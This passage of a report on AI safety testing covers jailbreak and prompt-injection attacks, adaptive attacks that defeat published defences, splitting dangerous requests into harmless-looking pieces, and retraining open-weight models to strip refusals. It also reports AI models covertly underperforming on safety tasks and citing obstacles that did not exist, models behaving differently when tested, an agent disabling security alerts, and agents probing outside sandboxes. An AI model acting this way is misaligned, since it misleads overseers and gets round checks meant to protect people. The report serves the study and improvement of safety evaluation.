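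A high threshold makes sense because a company that treats every harm as an emergency may neglect the worst ones. OpenAI also says this framework is only one part of its wider safety work. But if testers build scenarios only for the harms the framework tracks, nobody will find out whether the safeguards would stop the rest.

Even for tracked harms, a company has to connect the harm to something it can observe in a model. OpenAI does this with capability thresholds. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating describes what the model can do, so estimating how many people would be hurt requires a scenario.

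### AI stress tests for banks

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees financial firms' conduct, to start AI-specific stress tests. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted firms to be ready for market shocks triggered by automated systems. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that neither regulator was running AI-specific cyber or market stress tests.

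According to FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis*, one of the committee's scenarios was herd behaviour. MPs feared that AI trading systems would make similar decisions during a shock and turn it into a crisis. They also worried about how many firms depend on a few American technology companies. An outage at one of them could disrupt many banks at once, even if each bank had tested its own systems carefully.

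On 16 April, the committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Writing for the Bank, Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate AI stress test. Breeden also rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank was analysing a range of ways AI could affect the economy and markets, and planned to use the results in its broader stress tests. It was also adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests, and working with other countries to simulate when AI trading agents would herd.

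Running simulations before a formal test is reasonable if nobody yet knows how trading agents behave together, because the test would otherwise rest on guesses. But Breeden also wrote that, although firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, the risks could grow quickly. If they do, a supervisor that waits for the simulations may test for herding too late.

The Bank's analysis also includes another kind of shock, a sharp fall in the price of AI-related assets, which could do more damage to the British economy as AI companies borrow more. This can happen without any AI system malfunctioning, so a test of AI safeguards would not include it. A supervisor planning an "AI stress test" therefore has to say whether the scenario is about AI systems failing, criminals using them, or investors losing money on them.

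### A reverse stress test of the biology assistant

For example, the unacceptable outcome could be an outbreak that kills at least 1,000 people and would not have happened without the assistant. Engineers would work back from it with a fault tree, a diagram that shows which events must all happen to cause the outbreak and where any one of several would be enough.

If the cause is an attack, four things must happen. A novice has to get enough help from the assistant, turn that help into a working pathogen, and release it. The authorities must then take too long to stop the spread, which means more than 60 days for the infection described earlier.

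The developer has most control over whether the novice gets help, and any one of several failures would be enough to let that happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the novice needs 50 dangerous answers, that the two filters and the refusal training each stop nine in ten dangerous requests, as before, and that the developer bans an account after ten blocked requests.

| What goes wrong | Requests needed | Accounts needed |
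|---|---|---|
| The novice keeps rewording requests, and the three safeguards fail independently | 50,000 | About 5,000 |
| One style of rewording gets past all three safeguards whenever it gets past one | 500 | 45 |
| A faulty update switches off both filters and the logs that trigger bans | 500 | 1 |
| The novice splits each dangerous question into four that look harmless | 200 | 1 |

A developer that considers only independent failures would conclude that an attacker needs thousands of accounts. A shared weakness cuts this to 45, and one determined person might manage that many.

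With the faulty update, the novice needs only one account because the bans depend on the filters' logs. Testers can easily miss this link when they examine each safeguard separately. However, the novice has to be active while the fault lasts. At 50 requests a day, getting all 50 answers would take ten days, so if the developer noticed the fault within a day, the novice would get about five.

Splitting the questions is the least demanding route in the table because it takes the fewest requests and doesn't require any safeguard to fail. Each filter correctly classifies each question as harmless, so an ordinary test would show the safeguards working perfectly. Better filters that still check each question separately wouldn't help much. The developer would need to examine all of an account's requests together, and perhaps look for links between accounts.

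This route requires skill because someone has to know which harmless questions to ask and how to combine the answers, and a novice may not. But a more knowledgeable friend or another AI model might split the task into those questions, so the developer should test novices with that kind of help. Even if they succeed, they would still have to do the laboratory work, which most beginners in the 2025 trial could not complete.

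The table also omits the case in which a legitimate laboratory has an accident after following the assistant's bad safety advice. This could happen without an attacker or a jailbreak, although the laboratory's own precautions would have to fail. Testers who started from "an attack kills 1,000 people" would have no reason to consider such an accident, but starting from "an outbreak kills 1,000 people" would at least allow for it.

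## What should a test assume about attackers?

A novice who keeps rewording blocked requests might need thousands of accounts to get dangerous help from an AI biology assistant, while a novice who splits each question into harmless-looking parts might need only one account. The safeguards are the same in both cases, so a test result means little unless the testers also describe the attacker.

### What to state about the attacker

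The description should cover the attacker's skill, money and time, the number of attempts, knowledge of the defence, access to other models, and access to the model's weights. For the biology assistant, lenient and realistic values might look like this:

| Assumption | Lenient | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A novice who has never used a jailbreak | A novice who can copy a jailbreak that an expert wrote |
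| Money | The price of one subscription | Up to $30,000 |
| Time | One afternoon | Several months |
| Attempts | One per question | Hundreds, spread over many accounts |
| Knowledge of the defence | None | Knows about the filters and bans, and learns from each refusal |
| Other models | None | A weaker model that anyone can download and that doesn't refuse |
| The model's weights | No access | No access while the developer keeps them secret, full access if it publishes them |

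The realistic values are judgements, and a developer may have good reasons to choose others. The $30,000 is the upper limit in Clymer and colleagues' definition of a novice. Several months seems fair because someone serious about building a weapon has no reason to give up after the week or two that a red team might spend.

An attacker's skill is easy to misjudge because someone who knows little about jailbreaks can still use other people's. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, attacked four leading models in July 2026 and reported the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Some of the successful jailbreaks were built from parts that anyone could find in public forums and code repositories in about 15 minutes.

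FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one that worked in every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by its method would cost more than $14,000. A novice with $30,000 could easily afford to find one for Grok or Gemini and might be able to afford it for the other two. But these estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and a novice would need a substitute for it.

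Access to other models matters partly because an attacker can try another model when one refuses. A weaker model can also help an attacker get more out of a stronger one, as the tests of covert misuse below show.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Researchers who propose a defence often test it on a fixed list of attacks that worked against older models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

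Ten of the defences were tested against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it acts against its user. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks. For seven of the twelve defences, the researchers compared fixed and adaptive attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
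|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |

The other five defenses did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, succeeded 96% of the time, compared with a reported 2%. Data Sentinel's developers reported that their detector missed almost nothing, but the attackers got past it every time. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model on examples of attacks.

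A fixed list of attacks can reveal little about whether a defence works. GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted every fixed attack, yet adaptive attacks succeeded on 75% of tasks. If a developer had added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini and run only the fixed attacks, the filter would have appeared to work perfectly. Adaptive attacks also showed a real benefit from PIGuard, which reduced their success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 49%. However, PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

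Some of the attackers were programs. In the main automated attack, an AI model generated an attempt, received the defended system's response and tried again, up to 800 times per task. Successful attacks usually took far fewer attempts, with medians ranging from 13 to 110 depending on the model and the defence.

The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They did not tell participants which defence they faced, or whether there was one, but together the participants beat every challenge. Of the 29 challenges that the automated search also attacked, the search beat 69% and the best individual who tried them all beat 75%. A developer that hires one excellent tester may therefore miss a quarter of the weaknesses that a crowd would find after release.

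Security engineers usually assume that attackers know how a defence works, a convention Nasr and colleagues trace to an 1883 work by Kerckhoffs. They tested a defence called MELON on the model Llama 3.3 70B. An automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with full information about it. Keeping the design secret would have helped a little, but only until attackers learned it.

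These results are strongest as evidence about the original tests, which found near-zero attack success against defences that failed almost completely a short time later. They don't give a failure rate for the biology assistant, because most of the defences address a different threat and the researchers generally tested each one alone, without account bans or anyone reviewing suspicious users. The researchers do say that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters.

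### Do later tests agree?

JBShield is a detector that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal calculations, and its developers reported that in some settings no attacks succeeded. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) adapted an attack to the detector and succeeded 46% of the time on average, and 53% in the strongest setting. They then built a replacement and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. The replacement did much better than JBShield, although outsiders might attack it more successfully than its designers did.

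To test how long defences last, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid passwords and similar secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them, making ten attempts per round. After 25 rounds, or 250 attempts, most defences had begun to leak, but the attacker had not fully broken any of them. In longer runs, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself failed between rounds 39 and 277, so a developer who stopped testing after 25 rounds would have missed all of these failures.

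One defence did hold, a simple program that blocked any reply containing text from the secret instructions. The researchers found no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But they detected leaks by searching replies for the same kind of matching text, so a secret revealed in altered form could have escaped both the filter and the count. Several of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences, and the paper recommends those tools.

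*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports another exception. The defence works outside the model and limits what an agent can do. Ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive ones 2.6%, but the result is preliminary, with a sample size of three. An attacker who can adapt can still use the ordinary attacks, so adapting shouldn't lower the success rate. Either the difference is noise or the adaptive attack was weak.

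Both exceptions enforce a rule that someone can write down in advance, such as "never print this password" or "never email a stranger". The biology assistant's developer can't write such a rule, because there is no complete list of sentences that would help someone build a weapon. The assistant's filters have to judge meaning, like the filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated.

*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* tested how models respond to requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Direct requests succeeded 33.8% of the time, and one type of jailbreak succeeded 86.0% of the time. Success rates for individual models ranged from 2% to 96%, so an average across models is a poor estimate for any particular one.

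### What happens when attackers keep trying?

Many published results give the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If that chance is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. So

Chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes single-attempt rates for dozens of models. In November 2026, jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success per attempt on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. (For biological weapons, the figures were 6.2% and 2.9%.) The formula turns the chemical figures into these:

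| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |

On these assumptions, a 5.7% failure rate makes at least one success almost certain over 50 attempts. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a rate only a quarter as high, would probably fail at least once in 50 attempts. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, gives a measured success rate for prompt injection of about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would correspond to a 6.7% success rate per attempt.

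Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers differ in skill, and some requests are harder to get answered than others, so a string of failures often means the next attempt will fail too. Suppose one attacker in ten succeeds half the time and the other nine succeed 0.8% of the time. The average is still 5.7% per attempt, but only about 40% of these attackers would succeed at least once in 50 attempts, compared with the formula's 95%.

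Gray Swan's competition in November 2026 shows this unevenness. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, more than 1,200 each on average, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at least once, whereas practically all of them would have if each had made 1,200 independent attempts with a 2.8% chance of success. Many of the rest may have given up early. Those who succeeded averaged 133 successes each, which suggests that they had found methods they could reuse.

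The automated attacks on GPT-5 Mini show the same thing for tasks. Half of the successful attacks took 58 attempts or fewer. If every attempt on every task had been equally likely to succeed, success by attempt 800 would have been practically certain, but the search failed on a quarter of the tasks.

Learning has the opposite effect. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, the attacker usually made little progress for a long time, then found an approach that worked and suddenly extracted the secrets. Someone who estimated p from the early attempts would have put it near zero and concluded from the formula that the defence would last almost indefinitely. An attacker who is banned after ten blocked requests also has to open another account, and p doesn't account for the effort or expense of doing so.

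It is better to measure what attackers achieve as they put in more effort, as Clymer and colleagues do. Their curves include the effects of learning, bans and differences in skill, so nobody has to model these separately. If the curves show attackers still making progress in the last week, the test was too short to establish what they could achieve with more time. Estimating risk from these curves also requires assumptions about how many people would try and how long they would persist.

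*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found that the success of jailbreaks depends on the threat model, the number of attempts, the defence and who or what judges the answers. Ulurmak and Kurban want researchers to set the number of attempts before a test begins. Otherwise testers can stop while the result still looks good, and two developers can report very different jailbreak success rates for equally strong safeguards.

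### Misuse that looks harmless

A jailbreak test usually counts a success when a model answers a request it should have refused. An attacker who splits a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions never has to make such a request. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how well this works. The attacker in the study uses a strong model that refuses dangerous requests and a weak one that will help with anything but lacks the knowledge the task requires. The weak model breaks up the task, the strong model answers the pieces, and the weak model combines the answers.

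The researchers began with 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 on biology that weak models usually got wrong, a model with strong safety training refused, and strong models could answer when they didn't refuse. Attackers could query the strong model 12 times per question.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Task split into pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
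| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 looked by far the safest when the researchers asked directly or used ordinary jailbreaks, but splitting the task helped attackers more against GPT-5 than against any other model. An ordinary jailbreak worked slightly better than splitting the task against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions anyway. A developer that improves its model's refusals may therefore push attackers towards a method that its tests don't include.

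The 50.6% overstates what an attacker would learn. The questions were multiple-choice, so random guesses would sometimes be right, while a refusal always counted as wrong. Brown and colleagues define the attacker's gain as the success rate with the strong model's help minus the success rate with the weak model alone. This is a better measure than the rise from 1.3% because it excludes what the attacker could have done without the strong model. Answering 50 exam questions also doesn't mean someone can make a pathogen, as the laboratory trial of novices showed.

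In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. He died in the attack, which injured seven other people. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. It isn't clear that he was trying to hide anything. People planning an attack also have ordinary questions, and there is no good reason for a filter to block the one about fireworks if it checks that question alone.

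The researchers found that split-up requests were much harder to detect individually than jailbreaks. Defences that look at everything a user has asked worked better, but they depend on users keeping the same account. For the biology assistant, a realistic test would give the attacker a second model and several accounts, let the attack run over many conversations, and score the assembled answer. It would also need to include ordinary biology students, to see how many the developer would ban by mistake.

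### When the attacker can retrain the model

The assistant's filters and bans work only because its developer runs the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy without them. Refusal training stays in the model, but further training can remove it. A test of the published version is therefore weak evidence about the version a determined attacker would use.

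Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI had researchers play the role of an attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers then retrained the model to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

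Retraining the model cut refusals to nearly zero without any loss of general ability. On one set of long questions about biological risks, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored higher than the human experts. In an ordinary safeguard test, that zero would have counted as a success. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

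OpenAI had also removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data. In principle this is harder to undo than a refusal, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without the same filtering, so the precaution seems to have achieved little.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained gpt-oss with existing models. It did worse on most of OpenAI's biology tests than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to attackers, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

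This is a much harder test than counting refusals, but OpenAI was judging a model that it wanted to release. The comparison with other open-weight models was fairly cautious, because the researchers did not retrain those models and so probably underestimated what they could do. I think a bigger problem is that small increases in capability from one release to the next can add up to a large one. A developer also can't withdraw published weights if better methods of retraining appear a year later.

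*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so the risk at first comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But if one of these groups publishes its altered version, anyone can download it. A developer worried only about novices should therefore still test against an attacker with a large budget, because novices may end up using that attacker's work. The framework also recommends that developers of open-weight models act at lower levels of dangerous capability than developers who keep control of their models.

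### Can the attacker be too strong?

An attacker with unlimited money, time and knowledge will get past any AI model's safeguards. A test that assumes such an attacker gives the same result for a developer that spent a year on its defences as for one that did nothing, so it doesn't help a manager decide whether to release the model.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence worked. They say they weren't studying how hard it was to break. Their approach was sensible for checking claims that almost no attacks succeed, since one good attack disproves such a claim, but it is less useful for choosing between two imperfect defences. The researchers say that filters can be worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

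Even cryptographers assume the attacker has limits. Many codes would fail against someone with enough computing power, but people rely on them because nobody has that much. Nasr and colleagues accept this reasoning but argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in that sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in 24 hours. The disagreement is therefore about where to set the limit, which depends on who the developer is trying to stop.

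Assuming a limited attacker lets a test distinguish between models, as FAR.AI's prices show. An unlimited attacker would presumably break both Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, but $58 and more than $14,000 are very different obstacles for someone working alone. The prices are rough because they assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks, so a model that did well may have weaknesses that the test didn't look for.

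The biology assistant's developer could run the test with two attackers. One is a novice with $30,000, several months and any jailbreak already in circulation. The other is an expert with the same budget who can invent new jailbreaks. If the novice fails and the expert succeeds after spending $5,000, the developer knows that the safeguards will stop novices only until an expert shares the method, so it needs to find out quickly when that happens.

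## What if the system behaves differently under test than in use?

Even if testers describe the attacker correctly, a test can mislead them because it also depends on assumptions about the AI system. They usually assume that the model performs as well as it can and behaves as it would with real users, that the test tasks resemble real work, and that people will use the version tested. They may not notice when one of these assumptions is false.

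### Getting less out of the model than users will

Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that reveals less than it can do in real use. Testers may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than users will. Suppose the model behind the biology assistant solves a hard laboratory problem in one attempt out of 20. A tester who asks once per problem will report a score of 5%. A user who asks 20 times and can recognise the right answer has a 64% chance of getting it, if the attempts are independent.

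Refusals also lower scores, as they did for gpt-oss on biology questions, but testers can easily see a refusal. Underperformance is harder to spot when the model attempts the task, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that Astra abandoned working solutions on safety research tasks and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

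OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as capabilities work, and scored the results against a hidden list of requirements. Astra met about 16% of the requirements under the capabilities framing and about 10% under the safety framing. A tester who used only the safety framing would have underestimated Astra's ability by more than a third. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half.

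Marcus Williams, speaking for the researchers, said they had no evidence that Astra did this strategically. He thought it more likely that the model treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. If so, the same thing could happen with questions about pathogens, which look more suspicious than most coding tasks, and give the developer falsely low scores on the subject that worries it most.

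Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that people could instruct a model to sandbag, or that a model could do it unprompted to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Poor tools can lower a model's test scores even when the model is cooperating fully. Anthropic had teams of experts use its Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological tasks, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model. A determined group could spend weeks fixing such problems, so the low scores are less reassuring than they look.

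### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports the scores on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On transcripts of AI agents at work, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 and human reviewers 0.996. Ordinary chats were harder, with the best models at 0.71 to 0.77 and the humans at 0.81. Models used formatting and artificial web pages as clues, but they all answered "test" too often.

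OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes models becoming more aware of being tested with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models more easily detect inconsistent replies from tools, made-up data, and obstacles that seem planted, so they can recognize an environment as artificial when an earlier generation did not. Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also detect evaluations, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

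Awareness of being tested does not come only from safety training. OpenAI researchers found that reasoning about the test scenario itself increased in o3 and later models during training meant to improve capabilities.

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts the result only if the model acts on it, and experiments have produced conflicting results about what models do. According to Quartz, when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal sense that it was in a test, the model misbehaved more in some cases. This suggests awareness had been making the model look better than it was.

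A small experiment from November 2026 offers similar evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice, a writer on the forum LessWrong, describes giving models a task that tempted them to cheat. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result covers a single task, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, "very tentative".

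OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. According to Infobae, all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned being in a test in their written reasoning in 57% to 84% of test runs, but also in 5% to 24% of real cases.

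The models seem to have done worse because they misread what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect the warning, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it for a prompt injection. The mistake is understandable, since a model should ignore planted instructions.

Hsu and Arnesen checked whether these beliefs caused the difference. Telling models only that they were in an evaluation had no significant effect, but naming the correct objective and naming a wrong one shifted success substantially in opposite directions. This is better evidence than the comparison with Codex, where the researchers could only approximately match tests to real cases.

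Awareness of being tested can also bring out behaviour that is otherwise absent. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this model still refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to comply by telling it that its answer would be graded and letting it see the grader. Few developers would release a model trained this way, but its behaviour shows why testers can't assume that models always behave better when watched.

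A tester therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to the measured risk. It would be more useful to know how far a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its safety audit and found signs that awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Without one, readers can't tell from the 43% whether the audit made the model look too safe or too dangerous.

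Reading a model's written reasoning can't reliably show whether it behaves differently under test. According to the forum summary *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an earlier Mythos model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning either in its reasoning. Counts of how often models mention a test, including OpenAI's, therefore probably underestimate how often models recognise one. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien still wants policymakers to keep models' reasoning readable, because it is one of the few ways to catch the problem.

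### One question against a long job

Many safety tests ask a single question and check whether the model refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor only means it scored better on tests someone built. In one of its examples, a user disguises a romance scam as a search for a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can show that the user wants to target vulnerable people.

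Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user, so that each message responds to what the tested model has just written. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point, according to Business Standard. This rule is sensible for dangerous information, which a user needs to obtain only once. Longer conversations also produce more failures under this rule, so testers have to use conversations of the same length to compare two models.

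Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, measured how much difference this makes. They work for Cisco, which sells security products, and tested 15 models from five companies with both single prompts and longer exchanges. Cisco and Cybersecurity Dive give these success rates for attacks:

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 2.2% to 3.6% | 11.2% to 16.2% |
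| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| All 15 models | 2% to 65% | 8% to 88% |

GPT-5.4 looks as safe as the Claude models on single prompts but does clearly worse in longer exchanges. A customer comparing them on the usual single-prompt score would not see this difference. Some of the decline probably comes from the attacker having more chances, but an attacker in a real conversation has them too.

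Refusal can also be the wrong thing to measure. A model that declined every question about suicide would score well on a refusal test but would not help a person who needed it. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to count both the harmful requests a model fulfils and the harmless ones it wrongly rejects. The biology assistant's developer should count both too, because otherwise the assistant could score better by refusing to discuss biology.

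### Saying what one would do

Some tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. In one, the model is a babysitter who must choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. A modern model is unlikely to get this wrong, and a right answer is weak evidence of how an AI agent would handle a real household's emails, calendar and payments.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers can't stand in for behaviour. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it information and turns its output into actions. The answers would be a good guide only if behaviour stayed the same despite four differences between the bare model and the agent:

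- **Inputs.** A questionnaire might state outright that the company will replace the model tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. An agent would have to work this out from an email about an upgrade, buried among lunch plans and a fire safety policy.
- **Outputs.** The questionnaire offers a few options, often just yes or no. An agent with a keyboard and mouse could do almost anything a remote worker can.
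- **Interactions.** An agent acts, sees what happened and acts again, whereas most questionnaires stop after one answer.
- **Internal processing.** The scaffold structures an agent's reasoning and planning, which can lead it to a different decision.

Questionnaires also rely on a model being able to predict its own behaviour and reporting it accurately. Psychologists test this in people, for example by checking whether those who describe themselves as outgoing behave that way.

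Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question remains open. Their argument shows only that a model's answers are poor evidence of how an agent will behave, not that agents behave worse than the answers suggest. A case from inside OpenAI, reported by Infobae, supports them. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the order to cover monitoring notifications. A model asked whether it would disable security alerts would presumably answer no. A questionnaire would have caught the problem only if its author had thought of that misunderstanding.

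### When the tested version isn't the one in use

Even a realistic test applies only to the version of the system that was tested. For example, thezvi notes that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. This difference makes the estimate more cautious, but the estimate becomes less cautious if a developer keeps improving a model after the test.

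Products built on the same model can have different safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, share one underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A test of the model's capabilities applies to both products, but testers who relied on results from Fable's filters could badly overestimate the protection on Mythos.

A model's behaviour can also depend on the instructions a business gives it. In November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, a test that gives agents routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment) and leaves something useful just outside it. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked outside the sandbox, or reached or tried to reach what was there, 21% to 32% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). When the instructions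 described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. A developer that tested only with those instructions could underestimate tenfold how often the behaviour occurs for customers who leave them out.

A growing number of users can also weaken a safeguard that nobody has changed. Suppose one in 1,000 of the biology assistant's users needs a human review each day, and the developer's staff can handle 200 reviews a day. They can review all 100 daily cases without delay when there are 100,000 users, but a million users would produce 1,000 cases a day, and 800 of them would have to wait. The filters would still pass the same test, but a suspicious user might keep an account for weeks longer.

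Ulurmak and Kurban recommend "version-locked" evaluation, which ties a result to a fixed version of the model. Testers should also fix the settings and safeguards. This shows when a result is out of date, but a company that changes its model every few weeks may always be relying on an old test.

### Making the test more like real use

Testers can start by making test environments more realistic. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes simulations of how models might behave while helping with safety research inside AI companies. Anthropic bases some scenarios on transcripts of its own staff using AI models and adds realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard. But one wrong date or an implausible reply from a tool may be enough for a strong model to recognise the test, and testers have to look for such clues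 again with each new generation of models. Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, so it doesn't intend to rely on realism alone.

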